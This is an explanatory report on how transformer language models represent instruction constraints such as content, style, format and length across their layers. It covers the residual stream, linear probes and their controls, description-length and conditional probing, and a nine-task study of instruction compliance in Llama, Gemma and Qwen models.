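# Where and How Gradually Neural Networks Represent Different Constraints Across Their Layers

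## What a layer does and what it means for a constraint to appear at one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train most of these models to follow instructions, which often include conditions. "Write a formal note that contains the word house" has two. A program can check for the word by searching the note. Deciding whether the note is formal takes some judgement, though most readers would agree about most notes. A *constraint* is a condition like these, which a person or a program can check against the output.

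The network is a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical small model, and producing each word of the note takes a pass through all of them. An early layer might handle "house" and a late one formality, or nearly every layer might do a little of both. Researchers can measure this, but asking which layers handle which constraint can mean several things, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one meaning to answer another.

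### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, as a set of components that exchange information only through the residual stream.

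Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. At the last token of the prompt, for instance, each attention head (one of several units working in parallel) computes a weight for every position up to that one and copies in a weighted mixture of what the streams there contain. Without attention, nothing about the word "formal" could reach the position where the note begins. The *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle) works on each position separately and computes new information from what is already there. Both parts add their results to the stream:

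h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

h(l) is the stream entering a layer, and h(l+1) is the stream leaving it. Attention computes its output from h(l), and the MLP block computes its output from the sum of h(l) and attention's output. After the final layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to draw the next token.

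One can apply the update repeatedly and write the whole history as a single sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms:

h(l) = h(0) + the attention and MLP outputs of every layer before this point

Both formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part receives it. For a fixed input, this mostly changes the weight of each contribution, so the stream can still be treated as a sum.

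Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer number alone means little when comparing them. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) study Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which have 32, 26 and 24 layers. Layer 12 is 38 per cent of the way through the first, 46 per cent through the second and halfway through the third. *Relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is a convention for putting them on one scale. It works well if a deeper network spreads the same stages over more layers, but badly if it completes the early stages in the usual number of layers and uses the extra ones for something else.

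### Why a sum makes "where" hard to answer

Each layer adds to the vector in the stream instead of replacing it, so information that layer 5 adds is still in the total at layer 20, even if the fourteen layers between did nothing with it. If each layer built a new vector, layer 20 would have to rebuild that information for it to be visible afterward. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a kind of memory, in which information persists until a later layer deletes it by adding its negative. So a researcher who finds formality in the stream at layer 20 can safely conclude only that some layer up to that point added it, or that it was in the embeddings all along.

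Persistence also doesn't guarantee that later layers can use the information. Each layer adds to the stream, so an early contribution becomes a smaller share of the total. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which covers reading and editing the stream directly, describes such a contribution as "buried under what follows it". Layer 30 receives only the total, so it cannot retrieve layer 3's output separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes an architecture that removes this limit by letting a layer attend over the separate outputs of earlier layers, much as ordinary attention operates over tokens. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of the kind described above use the plain sum.

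The order of the layers is also a poor guide to the order of the computation. Multiplying the matrix layer 3 uses to write to the stream by the matrix layer 30 uses to read from it shows how strongly layer 30 picks up what layer 3 wrote, without involving the twenty-six layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products *virtual weights*, and every pair of layers has them. Neighbouring layers, meanwhile, may hardly interact. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that two layers in an additive stream are "almost parallel branches", since the later one has access to the earlier one's output but need not use it. A network could compute half of its signal for "formal" in layer 14 and half in layer 15, with neither half depending on the other, and then the signal could not be assigned to either layer alone.

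The stream also has to combine the outputs of many more neurons than it has dimensions into a single vector. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Every token position has its own stream, so describing where a constraint appears requires both a layer and a position. The position is easy to forget when looking at a plot with layers along the bottom. At layer 14, for example, a constraint might show up at the word "formal" in the prompt but not at the last token before the note or at the fourth word of the note.

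### Sorting the constraints

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, offer one published scheme. Their benchmark has 820 instructions and tests how many constraints a model can satisfy together, adding them one at a time, up to five. It divides constraints into five types:

- Content constraints restrict what the answer covers. "Recommend five films" becomes "five Chinese films", then "five Chinese films released before 1990".
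- Situation constraints supply a background that the answer has to suit, such as a small child at home in a question about working remotely.
- Style constraints concern tone, sentiment, formality or empathy, as in a request to answer like Shakespeare and with some humour.
- Format constraints concern structure and presentation: a table with two named columns, say, or explanations of at most 20 words.
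- Example constraints ask the model to pick up a pattern from worked examples, some of them deliberately misleading.

A sixth, mixed group combines types within one instruction, and there the benchmark counts words that must or must not occur as content.

The situation and example types are hard to study across layers because they rarely come down to one property that a researcher can check in the output. Length should be separate from format because they require different things of a network. To stop after ten words, it needs something like a running count, while to produce a JSON object (a standard notation for structured data), it needs to open a bracket and follow a syntax. *IndicIFEval* (2026) already makes this split, regrouping the instructions of IFEval, a popular benchmark of automatically checkable demands, under keywords, format and length. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on recovering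 instructions from a model's activations, also keeps length and format separate.

That leaves four categories. A *content constraint* concerns what the output says: required words, forbidden words, topic. A *style constraint* concerns how the output says it, which takes in tone, register, sentiment and formality. A *format constraint* governs the arrangement of the text, and a *length constraint* its amount. Rocchetti and Ferrara, whose nine tasks include the demands for the word "house" and for a formal text, draw the lines elsewhere:

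| Demand | Jiang and colleagues | Rocchetti and Ferrara | Four categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the word "house" | content | lexical | content |
| Write about sports | content | semantic | content |
| Write a positive review | style | semantic | style |
| Write a formal text | style | stylistic | style |
| Use exactly four words | format | structural | length |
| Answer as a JSON object | format | structural | format |

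The sentiment row is hard to categorize. Two people could look at identical measurements and disagree about whether "style" appears late in the network because one grouped sentiment with topic and the other grouped it with tone. The content category is also mixed, since it groups a single required word, which a string search can find, with a topic, which the text may never name. It is therefore usually safer to compare individual demands than whole categories.

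### "Learned" and "distributed"

To say that a network "learns formality at layer 20" might mean that, as one prompt passes through the finished network with its weights fixed, information about formality builds up in the stream until it is clear by layer 20. Or it might mean that training adjusted the weights of layer 20 until the network could write formally at all, which takes many passes and happens before any user arrives. Depth and training time are separate axes, so an ability that arrives late in training could end up in an early layer. Researchers can measure along both axes. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), for instance, takes saved copies of a model from successive points in training and maps which layers in each copy hold the neurons most closely tied to particular concepts. It helps to keep "learn" for training and to say that information *appears* or *builds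 up* during a single pass.

"Distributed" has the same problem. Applied to the stack, it means the opposite of localised. A behaviour is *localised* if it depends on one layer or a few, so that changing those layers alone removes or alters it. It is *distributed* if it depends on contributions from many layers, none of which is decisive alone. In practice, where to draw the line between the two is a matter of choice. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models assemble a word from its fragments, calls the process concentrated when one to five layers close 80 per cent of the gap in its measure of assembly, and distributed when it takes five to ten. Barez and colleagues caution that a component may have a real causal effect on a behaviour and still be only one of several that jointly produce it.

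The older use of the word, from neuroscience and early neural-network research, concerns whether each neuron in a single layer stands for one thing. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with four colours and four shapes. A purely local code gives each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. A compositional code needs eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a green square activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, but no single neuron means anything by itself. Olah argues that the last two codes spread information across neurons for different reasons. The compositional code builds an object out of independent features, while the dense code packs many unrelated items into few neurons, which researchers call *superposition*.

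In a real network, the counterpart of a colour is usually a *direction*, a particular combination of the stream's dimensions, and many neurons may contribute to it. Researchers still haven't settled how much superposition language models use. Barez and colleagues classify superposition as a hypothesis, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that individual MLP neurons are better units of analysis than commonly thought.

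Whether a constraint is distributed across layers is independent of whether it is distributed across neurons within a layer. Formality might depend on layer 20 alone but on a thousand neurons inside it, which would make it localised over layers and distributed within one. It could also be localised within each layer but distributed over layers, if it lay along a single direction to which twenty layers each add a little. We therefore can't infer how many layers matter from evidence that information is spread over many neurons.

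### Recognising a property and producing it

When a network reads a finished note, it may well represent that the note is formal. When it is asked to write a formal note, something in the residual stream has to favour formal words before any have been written. Recognising formality and producing it are different tasks, and they may not happen at the same depth.

Much of the evidence on constraints begins with the easier task of recognizing whether a text satisfies one. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's word-inclusion task, when the required word is "house", "I live in a tiny house" is a correct response and "The rent is too high" is an incorrect one. The test is whether the network's activations distinguish the two. At the end of the sentence, the activations could differ simply because the network has read "house" in one response and not in the other.

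Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, separate processing from production by token position. They use activations at the tokens of a text the model must judge as a proxy for processing, and activations at the tokens of its answer as a proxy for production. They offer this split as a tool for analysis, not as a claim about how the model divides its work. The answers in their tasks are "yes" or "no", and judging whether a text has a property is quite different from writing a text that has it. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, separate the stages by depth instead, looking for the layer where the model shifts from reading an instruction to carrying it out. They also use one-word answers, which keeps the measurement clean.

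Production is harder to separate from recognition when the model writes a whole note, because its own output comes back as input. By the twentieth word, its context includes the nineteen it has already written. If those are formal, the residual stream at that position can reflect their formality as well as any push towards more formal words. The best place to look for production is therefore the last token before the answer starts, where there is no output yet to recognise.

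### Four instruments

Researchers have four main ways to find out what a layer contributes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. *Ablation* means removing a layer, a component or a direction and measuring what the network loses. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. A *steering vector* is a direction added to the activations to push the output towards a property.

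A probe can show that a property is *readable* at a layer. The property is *used* only if changing that information changes the output, and only the other three instruments make such changes. Olah's coloured shapes illustrate the difference. In the purely local code, a simple probe could pick out everything red by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although nothing in that code stands for red. With any of the four instruments, researchers usually repeat the measurement at every layer and plot the result against depth, which gives a *depth profile*.

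## Measuring each layer with a probe

To draw a depth profile for formality, a researcher might proceed like this:

1. Collect labelled text, say 500 formal notes and 500 informal ones on the same subjects, and put 200 of them aside for testing.
2. Run every note through the frozen network once, and store the vector in the residual stream after each layer at one chosen token position.
3. For each layer, train a separate linear classifier to predict the label from that layer's vectors.
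4. Measure how often each classifier is right about the 200 test notes, and plot that accuracy against layer.

A linear classifier multiplies the vector h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned constant b for each label, and converts the results into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

With two labels, training the classifier means finding one direction in the stream and a threshold along it. The test notes matter because, for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier has thousands of weights and only 800 notes to learn from. It can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on those 800 notes means very little.

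*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Linear probes are appealing partly because training one is a convex problem, with no poor local solutions to get stuck in. A difference between two layers therefore can't come from bad luck in training one of the probes. The method also takes little compute. With the activations saved to disk, Alain and Bengio could process about 6,000 examples a second, compared with 100 when they ran the network each time.

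Their best-known result is for ResNet-50, an image classifier that adds each block's output to a running total, much as a transformer does. They trained probes to sort images into 1,000 categories. The probe on the raw input was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error rate fell to 94 per cent after the first block they measured and to 31 per cent after the last block. Across seventeen measurements, it rose only once, from 76 to 77 per cent.

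It may seem odd that the category becomes easier to read with depth, since a layer can't add information about the image. This is the *data processing inequality*: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal digits. All the information is there, but nobody could read it in time to run. Probe accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can get at the information, and that can rise while the total falls. (At a single token position in a transformer the total can rise too, because attention brings in information from other positions.)

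Probe accuracy can rise across the layers of an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before training. The random transformations happened to make the digits easier to separate.

We also shouldn't expect accuracy to keep rising up to the last layer of a language model. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the same categories it had learned to output, so its last layer had to make them easy to read. A language model's last layer has to predict the next token, and formality is useful there only as far as it helps that prediction. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers often give better results than the final one on a wide range of tasks. Accuracy can also fall in earlier layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large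 Language Models* (2026) reports that how well the input token can be identified falls towards the middle of the network, partly recovers, and then falls again near the end.

### Two ways to turn a profile into a number

Reducing each curve to a single depth makes it easier to compare many properties. The layer with the highest accuracy can serve as that depth, but it is unreliable when several layers score almost the same. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses two alternatives. The paper studies BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in masked words, and lets each probe draw on several layers at once because the information about one word may be spread across them.

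Their first measure comes from *scalar mixing*. The probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers:

h = γ × (s(0)h(0) + s(1)h(1) + … + s(L)h(L))

Layer 0 is the embedding, L is the last layer, and γ rescales the result. The weights s(l) are positive, add up to one, and are learned together with the rest of the probe. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful to the probe. The *centre of gravity* is the weighted average of the layer numbers, the sum of l × s(l).

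The other measure is *cumulative scoring*. The first probe uses only layer 0, the second uses layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain at layer l is the improvement in score when that layer is added. The *expected layer* is the sum of l × gain(l) divided by the total gain, with both sums starting at layer 1.

The two can disagree badly. Here is an invented profile for a network with six layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
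| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cumulative score (%) | 60 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Gain (points) | | 20 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Centre of gravity = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 1.50 + 1.50 = 4.25

Expected layer = (20 + 12 + 6 + 4 + 5 + 0) / 30 = 1.57

By the first measure the property sits about 70 per cent of the way up, and by the second about a quarter of the way. Neither is a mistake. Cumulative scoring credits the first layer at which a probe can get an example right, perhaps with a crude cue. The mixing weights show where a probe looks when it can choose among all the layers, and the clearest version may come much later. (They also depend on scale, since doubling a layer's vectors and halving its weight changes nothing.)

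An average also can't show whether the property is localised. The expected layer would be 3.5 if each of the six layers supplied five of the 30 points of gain, but also if layers 3 and 4 supplied 15 each, or if layers 1 and 6 did. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far each profile is from a flat one, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 bits for the even profile and 1.58 bits, out of a maximum of 2.58, for both two-layer profiles. So the divergence distinguishes concentrated gains from even ones, but only the curve shows whether concentrated gains come from neighbouring layers or from opposite ends of the network.

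### The order in BERT

Tenney and colleagues applied these measures to eight tasks in the 24-layer version of BERT. The tasks that come first in a traditional language-processing system also appeared earliest in BERT. Parts of speech (noun, verb) came first, followed by constituents (which words form a phrase) and dependencies (which word is the subject of which verb). Semantic roles (who did what to whom) came later, and coreference (whether "he" and "the doctor" refer to the same person) later still.

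The mixing weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers. For two semantic tasks, classifying the relation between two phrases and judging properties of a participant in an event, the weights were close to uniform, and the probes improved gradually across nearly all the layers. When labelling names as people, places or organisations, the probes resolved many examples at layer 1 and the rest gradually over the higher layers. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise or BERT represents it poorly.

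The two measures also disagreed in BERT, as they did in the invented profile. Gains were often largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can label many cases correctly from shallow statistics. Probes on the embeddings, which contain no context, tagged 89 per cent of words with the right part of speech.

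The tasks came in the same general order in the 12-layer version of BERT, each at roughly the same fraction of the network's depth. This somewhat supports comparing layers by relative depth, at least between two versions of one model.

Individual sentences often didn't follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" a place and later an organisation, meaning the team. Tenney and colleagues' poster for the paper shows that by layer 2 or 3 the probes had settled on "toronto" as the thing "smoked", and that the change from place to organisation came in layers 3 to 7. So the semantic role, which is supposed to come after the entity label, was settled before it.

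Tenney and colleagues call the work exploratory and note that it covers only what is readable in BERT, not how BERT uses it.

### Is it really a pipeline?

De Vries and colleagues (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the experiment with a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one, and found roughly the same order of tasks across the layers. Both models did best at part-of-speech tagging somewhere in layers 5 to 9, but there was considerable variation within the task that this overall peak didn't show.

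They trained a probe on each of 13 layers (including the embeddings) in both models. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85 per cent of the test words, so the differences between layers came entirely from the other 1,720 words. Among these, accuracy on conjunctions and other closed-class words (those in small fixed sets) rose for about six layers and then mostly held steady. Accuracy rose for longer on verbs than on nouns, and fell in later layers on adjectives and adverbs. In one sentence, the Dutch model's probes mistagged "maar" ("but") at layers 4, 5 and 10 but tagged it correctly at every other layer. Saying that part-of-speech information is "at layer 6" would describe these results poorly. A profile for "formality" could well hide the same variety, since contractions, greetings and word choice all contribute to formality.

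De Vries and colleagues also found cases where accuracy at a single layer fell while the accuracy of a cumulative probe, which also uses the layers below, improved. They suggest that the model discards some information to make room for new information. Accuracy may therefore stay level from layer to layer even when the information in those layers changes a lot.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, dispute the pipeline interpretation itself. Tenney and colleagues had judged the order largely by eye, so Niu and colleagues calculated how well each measure correlated with the tasks' order in the traditional pipeline. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer (0.933), but the centre of gravity's correlation of 0.319 was indistinguishable from chance with only eight tasks (p = 0.44).

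They also found that the gains of later tasks were spread more evenly across layers, with a correlation of −0.869 between a task's place in the pipeline and how concentrated its gains were. A more even spread is enough to raise the expected layer when the largest gains come early, as they did in BERT, where six of the eight tasks had their single largest gain at layer 1. In the invented profile, spreading the same 30 points evenly moves the expected layer from 1.57 to 3.5, although no layer specialises in anything. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data would fit equally well if surface, syntactic and semantic information were present in parallel across all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

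Their other statistical complaint is that layer numbers are ordinal. Layer 4 comes after layer 2, but it isn't twice as much of anything, so multiplying gains by layer numbers is questionable. This seems less damaging, because when they used ranks instead, the association with the pipeline was still fairly strong, at −0.793 (negative because of how they set up the ranking), though weaker than the association with flatness.

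Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights over layers and token positions for each sentence. They ran it on ten tasks with 20 random seeds. The layer with the highest weight varied widely. When the task was to detect swapped neighbouring words, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, in a model with only 12 layers. The weights over token positions were much steadier. A probe for tense, for example, focused on the verb at almost every layer.

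Syntactic and semantic tasks were nearly inseparable by layer, but two surface tasks were distinct from the rest. These tasks, identifying how long a sentence is and which words it contains, are the closest to checkable constraints. In a study by Jawahar and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues later reanalysed, probes for these two tasks did best at layers 3 and 4 of 12, while probes for all the other tasks did best at layer 6 or above.

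The order in BERT is probably real when averaged over many examples, at least between surface properties and the others. There is much less evidence that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before starting the next.

### Checking what the probe has learned

All of these results depend on the probe reading something the network represents rather than learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so "house" might always count as an adverb and "quickly" as a preposition. Because no grammar connects the words to the tags in this *control task*, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

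They tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers above its word embeddings. On the first of these layers, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise much more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't help.

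Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe may use it to help predict the part of speech.

The right control depends on which shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of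 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A study of constraints might need a similar control for text length if its formal notes tend to be longer than its informal ones.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret because, according to Barez and colleagues, one then can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that a control task may partly measure the network. Its probe reached 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Each word determines its tag, so a probe can use the network's representation of the words to predict even random tags.

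Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort instead, in bits. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15.

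Bob also needs the probe, so the total number of bits has to account for it. In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, use it to encode and decode the next one, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat. The total is smaller for layers from which the probe learns quickly. If there are 1,000 labels and the probe goes straight from guessing to giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 of them, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or 237 bits. If it needs 500 labels to get there, the total is 576 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov's other version, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and the two codes agreed in their experiments.

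On ELMo's embeddings, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), which would wrongly suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302), as it should be. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Changing the seed could reverse which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

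### What a layer adds

Neither check asks whether a layer contributes anything new. If the word "herewith" gives away that a note is formal, a probe can succeed on the embeddings, and success at layer 20 may reflect nothing more than the same word still being visible. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the probe a baseline B alongside the layer's activations h:

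conditional score = performance with (B, h) − performance with (B, 0)

In the second term, zeros replace the activations. Because the probe always has B, a layer's score doesn't depend on whether the layer keeps or drops information that B already supplies.

Conditional probing is different from subtracting one probe's score from another's. If a layer represented the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "run", a probe on that layer would do worse than one on the embeddings. Subtraction would therefore give a negative result, while conditional probing would give a positive one.

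Hewitt and colleagues used the embeddings as B throughout. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the embeddings faded, while the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the curve for sentiment, which this report treats as a style constraint.

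The baseline could instead be the previous layer, to measure what layer 14 adds to layer 13. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann argue for measures based on this gain rather than on the layer where accuracy peaks.

Researchers have now applied all of these methods to part-of-speech tagging on the same two layers of ELMo:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
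| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code, shorter is better (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Conditional score (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

Only selectivity ranks the second layer above the first, probably because the second layer makes word identity harder to read, which lowers the control score without making parts of speech any clearer. Conditional probing accounts for word identity more directly and still puts the first layer ahead, at 0.20 bits against 0.16, though this margin is half what simple subtraction gives. I would trust conditional probing over selectivity for comparing layers, and use selectivity mainly for choosing a probe.

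### How finely can one rank the layers?

The choice of input can matter as much as the choice of probe. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant a word is. They presented each word in three ways: alone, inside a fixed question, and in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. For words alone, selectivity had a pronounced peak fairly late in the network. For words in context, it was much flatter, staying at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak through large parts of the network. The same property in the same model could therefore look localised or spread out depending on how they presented the word. No property was ever easiest to read at the final layer.

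The order was more robust than the shapes. Word frequency tended to come early, and concreteness and emotional tone later. With the averaged sentences, the rank correlation between the orders in any two models was above 0.30, and for some pairs of models of the same type it was above 0.70.

Establishing an order like this takes a lot of data. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens (2026) trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to distinguish 16 categories of prompt, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning. The study used 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Bouwens calculates that, with 16 categories to rank, the true correlation between two models must be about 0.65 or higher for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A comparison of this size would often miss weaker agreement, such as Tikhomirova and Wulff found between some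 of their models.

Bouwens reports only whether a category becomes readable early, midway or late, because the finer ranking depends heavily on how the activations are scaled. The default ranking used standardised activations. The ranking from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with it, and scaling each prompt's vector to the same length gave a correlation of 0.101. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning become readable early in all four models. The models differ more in their late layers, where accuracy drops in Mistral-7B, for instance.

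## Nine instructions probed layer by layer

Few experiments test content and style constraints in the same way. Rocchetti and Ferrara did so with nine tasks, and their results are the most direct probing evidence on whether the two kinds of constraint appear at different depths.

Rocchetti and Ferrara wrote five prompt templates for each task and filled them with options: sixteen words to include or exclude, twenty word counts from 2 to 21, six character counts from 30 to 280, ten subjects for a JSON object, four news topics, and two options each for sentiment, register and toxicity. They followed each prompt with a ready-made response, either written by one of four language models or taken from web text, news articles, reviews or online comments. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained probes to tell compliant responses from non-compliant ones. Half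 of the examples were compliant, so guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers created failures by swapping responses between options. For instance, a good 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words. This kept the failures fluent, so a probe could not succeed by spotting broken text.

They probed at three kinds of position: the *connectors*, which are the special tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the response, the body of the response, and the end-of-sequence token that closes it. At each they trained linear probes and small neural networks on activations taken after the attention and MLP parts of each layer. The mean accuracies were as follows:

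| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | early |
| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | early |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | early |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | early |
| Register | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 | later |
| Word inclusion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | later |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 | later |
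| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 | later |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | later |
| All tasks, one general probe | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | |

"Early" means that accuracy passed 0.9 within the first layers, and "later" means that it peaked in higher layers. The means are below 0.9 because they average over all layers, probes and positions, including the connectors, where accuracy was close to 0.5. If the three positions count equally, a task with 0.5 at the connectors and perfect scores elsewhere would average (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The top three rows have means close to 0.83 and standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.24, so the spread mostly comes from mixing positions. By the same calculation, the mean of 0.69 for topic in Llama corresponds to roughly 0.79 once the response has begun.

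The early tasks are length, format and word exclusion. All the style constraints come later, but so do topic and word inclusion, which are content constraints. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that content appears before style.

Even the order of the tasks may partly reflect the quality of their labels. A program can check a word count exactly, but the labels for topic, sentiment, register and toxicity came with the source datasets, and people disagree about what is toxic. Noisy labels lower a probe's accuracy at every depth, so they could keep a task below 0.9 in layers that represent it well.

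The probes also had to detect whether a text matched its request, which is harder than recognising a property. Because the failures swap the two registers, a formal text is right after a request for formality and wrong after a request for informality, and the reverse holds for an informal text. Neither the request nor the text is enough to determine the label. A linear probe can't get the label by adding separate signals for the request and the text (the "exclusive or" problem), so it works only if the network has already compared them. A nonlinear probe could make the comparison itself, but the published curves average the results from linear and nonlinear probes. The late peak for register is therefore mainly evidence about when the network compares the text with the request, and formality itself may be readable in much earlier layers.

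### One signal for compliance, or nine

Rocchetti and Ferrara mainly asked whether a network has a single, task-independent signal for "I am following the instruction". They trained a general probe on all nine tasks together and compared it with the nine specialist probes. The specialist probes' simple average is 0.75 for Gemma, 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen, and the general probe scores 0.04 to 0.08 lower.

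That gap is weak evidence against a shared signal. A specialist can use cues peculiar to its own task as well as any shared signal, so it should outperform the general probe whether or not a shared signal exists. The transfer results are more informative. Specialists usually did poorly on other tasks' data, with exceptions among related tasks. In Llama, the topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Even the general probe, which had trained on every task, did not consistently beat the specialists on tasks that were new to them.

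They also tested whether one task's probe depends on information that another task's probe uses. An erasure algorithm, iterative nullspace projection, finds the directions from which a linear probe can read the source task and removes them from the target task's activations. The target probe then runs again, and its loss is

normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

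A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as a drop of 0.5 because the probe lost half of its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and any dependence often went in only one direction. In Llama, the topic probe relied on information from sentiment and word exclusion. The topic and word count probes in Gemma relied on information from several other tasks, as did the register probe in Qwen. Removing the information the general probe used had little effect on most specialist probes.

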